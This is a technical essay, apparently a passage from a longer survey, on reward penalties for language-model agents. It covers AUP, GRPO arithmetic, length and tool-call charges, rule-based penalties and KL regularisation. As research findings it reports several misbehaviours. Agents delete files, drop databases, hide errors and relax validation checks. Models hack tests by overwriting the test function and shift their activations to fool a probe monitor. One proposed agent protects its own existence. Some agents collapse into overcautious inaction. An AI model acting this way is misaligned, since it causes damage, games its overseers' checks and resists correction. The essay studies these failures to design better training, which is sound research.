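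The pessimists are probably right to doubt a fully neutral measure, because some serious harms leave the agent's abilities unchanged. Their argument is weaker against measures that include some information about people. Krakovna considered neutrality unimportant, as long as designing the measure is easier than teaching an agent everything people value. An agent could learn some of what people value from how they have arranged a room, or from feedback on its side effects.

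In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and states that it does not reliably prevent power-seeking. He has since come to think it is a mistake to assume that a trained agent pursues its reward as a goal, because reward mainly determines which behaviour training strengthens. If he is right, a proof about the best policy under a penalty may not describe the agent that training produces, and the designer has to rely more on testing that agent's behaviour.

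Another response is to measure people's abilities directly. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP protects the agent's own options, which may not be the ones people need. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an agent that increases people's ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. The designer doesn't have to know which goals people have, but the agent needs a good model of the world and of what people expect others to do.

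This approach brings back the off-switch problem. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) predicts that such an agent would manage resources fairly and sustainably, but would also protect its own existence, since people can do more with its help. The paper suggests making the agent assume a small chance that it will start to act at random or reduce people's power. The agent would then have a reason to make people less dependent on it.

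## Penalties in training language-model agents

Developers use reinforcement learning to train language-model agents to write software, run commands and deal with customers. The rewards include familiar kinds of penalty, such as those for long answers or destructive commands. But the usual training methods score each answer against other answers to the same prompt, so a penalty has an effect only if it differs between those answers.

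### Scoring answers against a group

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts each prompt several times. For an agent, an attempt is a whole run, including every command it issued. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

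Suppose an agent tries four times to fix a bug. It earns 1 for a fix and 0 for a failure, and loses 0.4 if it deletes an unrelated file. In the first three rows of the table, only the second attempt deletes the file.

| Group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| First two succeed | 1, 0.6, 0, 0 | 1.41, 0.47, −0.94, −0.94 |
| All succeed | 1, 0.6, 1, 1 | 0.58, −1.73, 0.58, 0.58 |
| All fail | 0, −0.4, 0, 0 | 0.58, −1.73, 0.58, 0.58 |
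| All succeed and all delete the file | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the first group, the attempt that deleted the file still has a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely. The penalty would have to exceed two thirds to reverse this. In the second and third groups, a penalty of any size would give the same advantages, because dividing by $\sigma$ cancels out its size. In the last group, the penalty has no effect.

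The penalty weight therefore matters only when the attempts also differ in some other part of the reward. This holds only if the developer divides by $\sigma$, and not every developer does. Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) subtracts the group mean without dividing by $\sigma$ for many of its coding tasks, so a smaller penalty leads to a smaller update.

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, explain the same effect through the variance of the rewards. With task reward $O$ and cost $c$, the variance within a group is

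$$\text{Var}(O - \lambda c) = \text{Var}(O) + \lambda^2\,\text{Var}(c) - 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(O, c)$$

When every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the first and last terms are zero, so any learning has to come from the variance of the cost. For the first group in the table, the formula gives $0.25 + 0.03 - 0.10 = 0.18$. The covariance is positive in this group because the attempt that deleted the file also succeeded, as often happens when breaking a rule is a shortcut.

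Groups with no variance in reward waste computation. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards groups that are all right or all wrong and generates new ones. A penalty can instead let the agent learn from them. Li and Shi trained a model on software bugs that it could hardly ever fix, so it learned nothing from the task reward alone. They added penalties for repeating a failed command or editing without testing, and credits for running tests and making edits. Productive actions rose from about 1.5 per episode to 6.5 in one training run and 11.4 in another, but the model still fixed no bugs. The credits directly rewarded some of the productive actions, but the penalized actions also became rarer.

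### Charging for length

Long answers cost money and time, but hard problems may need them. MiMo-V2.6 penalizes a successful attempt for being long compared with other successful attempts at the same prompt. If $\ell$ is the attempt's length in tokens (the word fragments a model produces) and $\ell^*$ is a chosen percentile of the successful lengths, the penalty is

$$X \left[\text{clip}\left(\frac{\ell/\ell^* - 1 - \delta}{s - \delta},\ 0,\ 1\right)\right]^{\gamma}$$

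The clip function limits its value to between 0 and 1. The tolerance $\delta$ is how far an attempt can exceed the reference length without a penalty. The ramp exponent $\gamma$ sets how steeply the penalty then rises, from linear at 1 to quadratic at 2. At the saturation point $s$, the penalty reaches its maximum, $X$. For example, with $\delta = 0.2$, $s = 1.2$, $\gamma = 2$, $X = 0.5$ and a reference length of 10,000 tokens, the penalties are:

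| Length in tokens | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 12,000 | 0 |
| 15,000 | 0.045 |
| 17,000 | 0.125 |
| 20,000 | 0.32 |
| 22,000 | 0.5 |
| 200,000 | 0.5 |

The penalty stops increasing beyond 22,000 tokens. If short attempts succeed with probability $p_{\text{short}}$ and very long ones with probability $p_{\text{long}}$, the long ones receive a higher average reward when $p_{\text{long}}(1 - X)$ exceeds $p_{\text{short}}$. With $X = 0.5$, this happens only if very long attempts succeed more than twice as often as short ones. For example, if short attempts solve a problem 20 per cent of the time and very long ones solve it 50 per cent of the time, their average rewards are 0.20 and 0.25 respectively.

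The cap is justified because failed attempts incur no length penalty. Without it, a successful attempt of 100,000 tokens in this example would incur a penalty of about 39 and earn less than a failure. Keeping $X$ below 1 ensures that a slow success always earns more than a failure. The penalty also applies only when enough of the group succeeds, so the model can still explore hard problems at length.

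A relative penalty can't stop all the attempts from getting longer together. If every successful attempt doubles in length, the reference length doubles too, and the penalties stay the same. According to the MiMo-V2.6 report, the penalty curbed rapid growth in length and improved generalization. Token counts still generally rose along with benchmark scores during training.

DAPO uses a fixed length limit instead. In its published setup for mathematics problems, a correct answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. The length penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then rises linearly to 1 at 20,480 tokens, the most the model can generate. A correct answer of that length therefore receives 0, which is still better than the −1 for a short wrong answer. The fixed limit prevents the gradual growth in answer length that a relative penalty allows, but it is the same for easy and hard problems.

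### Charging for tool calls

A penalty for each tool call discourages unnecessary calls, but it also discourages useful checks. Suppose reading a file before overwriting it prevents a failure once in 100 tasks. If success earns a reward of 1, the check raises the expected reward by 0.01, so with a penalty of 0.02 per call, the agent does better by skipping it.

Even a tiny charge per call can be harmful when each attempt's reward is compared with the others in its group and divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all succeed, but three use five calls and the fourth uses four because it skips a check. A charge of 0.02 per call gives rewards of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.92. The advantages are −0.58 for each careful attempt and 1.73 for the careless one, and a charge of 0.0002 gives exactly the same advantages. A designer who wants a small charge to have a small effect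 needs to either avoid dividing by the standard deviation or charge only for calls beyond the number a careful agent needs.

Li and Shi tested a per-step penalty on a four-stage task in which the agent had to read, write and test files. The penalty made the results worse, and they consider it useful only for very long tasks.

MiMo-V2.6 penalizes faulty tool calls, such as those with an invalid tool name or malformed arguments. In a successful attempt, the tokens of a faulty call get no credit. In a failed attempt, their negative advantage is multiplied by a factor $\kappa$ greater than 1. The training program adjusts the other tokens' advantages so that the totals stay the same. For example, suppose a failed attempt has 1,000 tokens, 100 of them in faulty calls, and each token starts with an advantage of −0.5. If $\kappa$ is 2 and the program balances this attempt alone, the faulty tokens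 get −1 each and the others about −0.44, which still adds up to −500. In practice, the program balances the totals over the whole training batch, within limits.

This balancing teaches the model which calls were faulty without increasing the total penalty for acting, which reduces the risk that it will stop using tools. The method suits clerical errors better than harmful actions, because a faulty call in a successful attempt loses only its credit.

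### Penalizing harmful actions

RLVP, the method in Li and Shi's paper, penalizes actions that break a rule even when they help with the task. Li works at Pine AI, whose agent makes phone calls for customers. Such an agent might settle a billing dispute by calling outside business hours or repeatedly phoning someone who doesn't answer, and a reward for settling disputes would encourage these calls.

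A program checks each action against fixed rules. If the action breaks one, the program applies a penalty of $\lambda$ to the tokens of that action, and if the action meets a requirement, such as reading a file before changing it, the program adds a credit. It normalizes these scores separately from the task reward, so that neither swamps the other. Li and Shi give four rules for designing the penalties:

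1. Penalize specific bad actions, and never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps.
2. Keep the task reward as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the correct action.
4. Make sure the agent sometimes tries the correct action during training, and that it can't fake compliance.

To satisfy the fourth rule, they add a few scripted demonstrations, because a credit can't reinforce something the agent never does. In one test, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. It never did so by itself, and every method based only on rewards failed. With just one demonstration, it learned to succeed on new examples.

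The penalty was tested on TerminalBench, where an agent works by running real shell commands. The rules flagged destructive commands, such as those that delete a directory or drop a database. The table gives averages over five training runs of a small model.

| | With penalty | Task reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 9.7 ± 6.0% | 12.2 ± 7.6% |
| Violations per episode | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
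| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

The agent with the penalty had less than a fifth as many violations as the agent without it, and it was more active, so it hadn't fallen into the inaction trap. Its success rate was slightly lower, but the difference was well within the variation between runs. Both agents failed at roughly nine tasks in ten, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a capable agent could keep its success rate under the penalty. Li and Shi acknowledge this, and say that a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under their direction.

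The inaction trap appeared in an experiment that removed the task reward. A model learning to prove theorems received only a penalty for each step that the proof checker rejected. Its success rate fell to roughly zero in all three training runs, since it could avoid errors by not attempting proofs. When the reward also included a credit for progress, the model still collapsed in two runs and reached full success in the third. Three versions with credits and no penalty did not collapse in any run.

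Badly chosen rules can have a similar effect. When Li and Shi tried general rules, such as confirming before a tool call, on simulated airline customer service, the agent learned to avoid the risky calls altogether. Rules derived from the airline's policies prevented this, but on average they did no better than the task reward alone. Fixed rules can block forbidden changes to a booking, but they can't determine which permitted change the customer wants.

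Another experiment replaced the fixed rules with the model's own judgement of its actions. The model flagged every violation, and about 6 per cent of its flags were false. Training with these judgements left violations at 0.94 per episode and success at zero. Training with the fixed rules gave 0.38 violations per episode and a success rate of 0.33 ± 0.47. Li and Shi call the rules decisive in every run, but one complete success and two complete failures would give the same average and spread over three runs.

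Xiaomi discouraged out-of-scope changes in training MiMo-V2.6 by comparing successful attempts at the same task. On many coding tasks, a grader model ranked these attempts by several criteria, including whether they avoided unintended effects outside the task. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, so each has an advantage of 0.5, and the grader gives the careless one a quality factor of 0.5. Redistributing the credit gives the careful attempt 0.67 and the careless one 0.33. The careless attempt's advantage remains positive, so training still reinforces it, but less strongly. Xiaomi's audits found that agents trained with this grader tended to make smaller changes that stayed within the request. Agents trained without it increasingly used workarounds such as hiding errors and relaxing validation checks.

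For some easier tasks, Xiaomi multiplies the test result by two quality scores. A failed attempt earns 0 whatever its scores, and a successful one can't earn less than 0, so a successful attempt that causes damage never earns less than a harmless failure. The reward floor in robot training has the same drawback. An attempt also earns 0 if the grader confirms that it relied on a leaked answer.

### One weight for every violation

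RLVP uses the same $\lambda$ for every violation, so the total penalty depends on the number of violations and not on the damage they do. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.3 for repeating a refused request three times and 0.1 for dropping a database, so an agent that had to choose between them would drop the database. As with any fixed penalty, a command that deletes 10,000 files is penalized the same as one that deletes a single file.

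The rate of 0.66 violations per episode doesn't measure how much harm remained, because the reduction could have come mainly from the milder violations. Benchmark designers could check this by reporting each kind of violation separately or by measuring the data lost.

Penalizing worse violations more heavily is an obvious improvement, but training that compares attempts within a group can then reinforce minor violations. Suppose four attempts do equally well at the task. Two break no rules, one commits a minor violation with a penalty of 0.1, and one drops a database with a penalty of 1. The advantages are 0.65 for each clean attempt, 0.42 for the minor violation and −1.72 for the dropped database. Training reinforces the minor violation because it scored above the group's average. If no attempt had dropped the database, the minor violation would have had a clearly negative advantage.

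Severity weights also have no effect in a group where only one attempt breaks a rule and all attempts otherwise earn the same reward, because the size of the penalty cancels out. A designer can avoid both problems by applying a fixed negative update to each harmful action, outside the group comparison. Rare disasters remain hard to train against because most groups contain no example of one, so blocking the commands that cause them is safer than relying on a penalty.

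### All-or-nothing and proportional penalties

When no fixed rule can identify bad behaviour, developers use a monitor that scores each answer. They can apply a full penalty above a threshold or make the penalty proportional to the score. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared these designs on programming problems. The model, Qwen3-4B, could cheat by overwriting the function that ran the tests. An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled.

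The monitor in the main comparison was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and gives a score from 0 to 1. A correct answer earned 3 points, and the researchers set the maximum penalty at 0.5, 1 or 2 times that amount. They trained each version ten times.

With low penalty weights, the model learned to cheat anyway, without first needing to learn to evade the monitor. Stronger penalties suppressed cheating better, but when the monitor was a probe, they also tended to train the model to shift its activations to lower the probe's scores.

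The proportional penalty at twice the correctness reward also led the model, in 40 per cent of runs, to stop solving problems and give only wrong answers that the monitor scored low. Many were short, valid programs that made no attempt at the problem. This is a form of inaction trap. To see how it can arise, suppose that a group of four wrong answers contains three honest attempts and a one-line stub that compiles, and that the maximum penalty is 6 and the threshold is 0.48.

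| Answer | Monitor score | Reward, proportional | Reward, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | −1.9 | 0.5 |
| Honest attempt | 0.5 | −2.5 | −5.5 |
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | −3.1 | −5.5 |
| Stub | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.5 |

With the proportional penalty, training reinforces only the stub, because no other answer scores above the group's mean of about −1.8. With the all-or-nothing penalty, the stub ties with the honest attempt that the monitor did not flag. A correct answer with a monitor score of 0.5 would earn a reward of 0.5 under the proportional penalty, barely more than the stub. Wong and colleagues explain that, at this weight, the average penalty is close to the full reward for correctness, so reducing the monitor's score becomes the model's main objective.

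Such collapses affected only 12 of the 670 training runs in the study. All the results come from one small model that answered without reasoning first. They still support using a weight large enough that cheating does not increase the total reward, but not so large that the monitor's score matters more than the task.

These results aren't evidence against making penalties proportional to damage. The monitor's score measures how suspicious an answer looks, and an all-or-nothing penalty suits it better because a proportional one would substantially penalize an honest answer that scored 0.4. A proportional penalty suits a measurement of harm, such as the number of unrelated files deleted, because an agent that deletes none receives no penalty.

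### Stacked penalties

Several moderate penalties can together outweigh the task reward. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a very small language model to write social media posts about news articles. The reward was higher for posts that resembled ones that had attracted a lot of engagement, and was typically between 0.1 and 0.8. They subtracted 0.2 to 0.3 for echoing the prompt, 0.1 for a lack of diversity, 0.15 to 0.2 for repetition, 0.2 for suspicious patterns and 0.2 for an empty answer.

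The model became extremely cautious. It first echoed its prompts, then its system instructions (the standing text that directs its behavior), and eventually any familiar text. Such caution can increase the total reward. For example, a creative post with a task reward of 0.6 and two penalties of 0.2 each ends up with 0.2, less than a bland post with a task reward of 0.3 and no penalties.

An earlier run of 347 steps had also ended with bland posts. In the first 80 steps, the eight posts in a group were varied and had rewards from 0.21 to 0.48. After about step 100, all eight consisted of the same title and link. Krishnan and Evans say that the model learned to treat a zero update as safe. A simpler explanation is that the bland post scored above the average while the other posts were still varied, so training made it more common. Once all eight posts were identical, every advantage was zero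 and the rewards gave no training signal to restore variety.

The researchers cut the penalties by 60 to 75 per cent and recommend keeping the maximum total below half of the typical positive reward. Their figures don't quite fit together, because they give 0.85 both as the harmful total and as the total after a reduction from 2.8. A total of 0.85 would also break their rule, since half of a typical reward is at most 0.4. Without a controlled comparison of different totals, the rule is best treated as a rough guide.

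A designer can also look for penalties that overlap. The repetition and pattern penalties both applied to repeated phrases, so one fault could count twice. Applying only the larger of two overlapping penalties fixes this without weakening either. Capping the total would be riskier, because further faults would add no penalty once a post reached the cap.

### Staying close to a reference model

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. This cost needs no list of bad actions. If $\pi_0$ is the reference model and $\pi$ the trained one, the training objective is

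$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D(\pi, \pi_0)$$

where $\beta$ is the penalty weight and $D$ measures the distance between the models. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and one alternative is the chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}, \qquad D_{\chi^2} = \sum_y \frac{\big(\pi(y) - \pi_0(y)\big)^2}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The sums run over all possible answers $y$. As an answer becomes more likely than it was under the reference model, its marginal penalty rises with the logarithm of the probability ratio for KL and in proportion to the ratio for chi-squared. The best policy therefore multiplies each answer's reference probability by a function of its reward that is exponential for KL and linear for chi-squared.

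Suppose a scoring error gives one bad answer 20 points while all others earn 0, and the reference model produces that answer once in a million attempts. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy under a KL penalty produces the bad answer 99.8 per cent of the time. Under a chi-squared penalty, the best policy produces it about once in 90,000 attempts, 11 times as often as the reference model.

The difference is greatest when scoring errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose the reference model has probability $1/M^3$ of giving an answer that the scorer overrates by at least $M$ points. A policy that gives such answers with probability $10/M$, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, gains at least 10 points on average from the errors.

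| Overrated by at least | How often the policy gives such answers | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 points | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 points | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

The policy can gain 10 points with almost no KL penalty by concentrating on rarer and larger errors. In the last row, it gives ordinary answers 99,999 times in 100,000, so its answers are hardly better or worse than the reference model's, even though its average score has risen by at least 10 points. It could gain any other amount in the same way, so no fixed $\beta$ prevents such gains.

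A chi-squared penalty does prevent it when the errors have finite variance. The gain from the errors can't exceed their standard deviation under the reference model multiplied by $\sqrt{D_{\chi^2}}$. In this example, the variance is 0.75, and with $\beta = 1$ the best policy gains only 0.375 points from the errors.

The heavy-tail argument doesn't apply to a reward with a maximum, such as 3 points for passing tests. If a KL penalty fails with such a reward, the more likely reason is that its weight is too small. Wong and colleagues used a weight of 0.001, and without a monitor the model learned to cheat in every run on their standard set of problems. Making a one-in-a-million answer certain adds 13.8 to the KL divergence, so at that weight the penalty would be about 0.014 if it were subtracted directly from the reward. GRPO applies the penalty somewhat differently, so this is a rough comparison.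 Krishnan and Evans used a larger weight of 0.1, but their penalty was zero until the divergence reached 0.01.

The chi-squared penalty also slows useful discoveries. If the one-in-a-million answer were a correct proof that deserved its 20 points, the best policy would still give it only once in 90,000 attempts. The divergence is also hard to estimate for long answers, because it depends on the product of probability ratios over thousands of tokens, whereas KL uses the sum of their logarithms. If the designer knows the highest score a good answer could deserve, capping the reward at that score removes the heavy tail, and a KL penalty with a large enough weight can then keep the model close to the reference.
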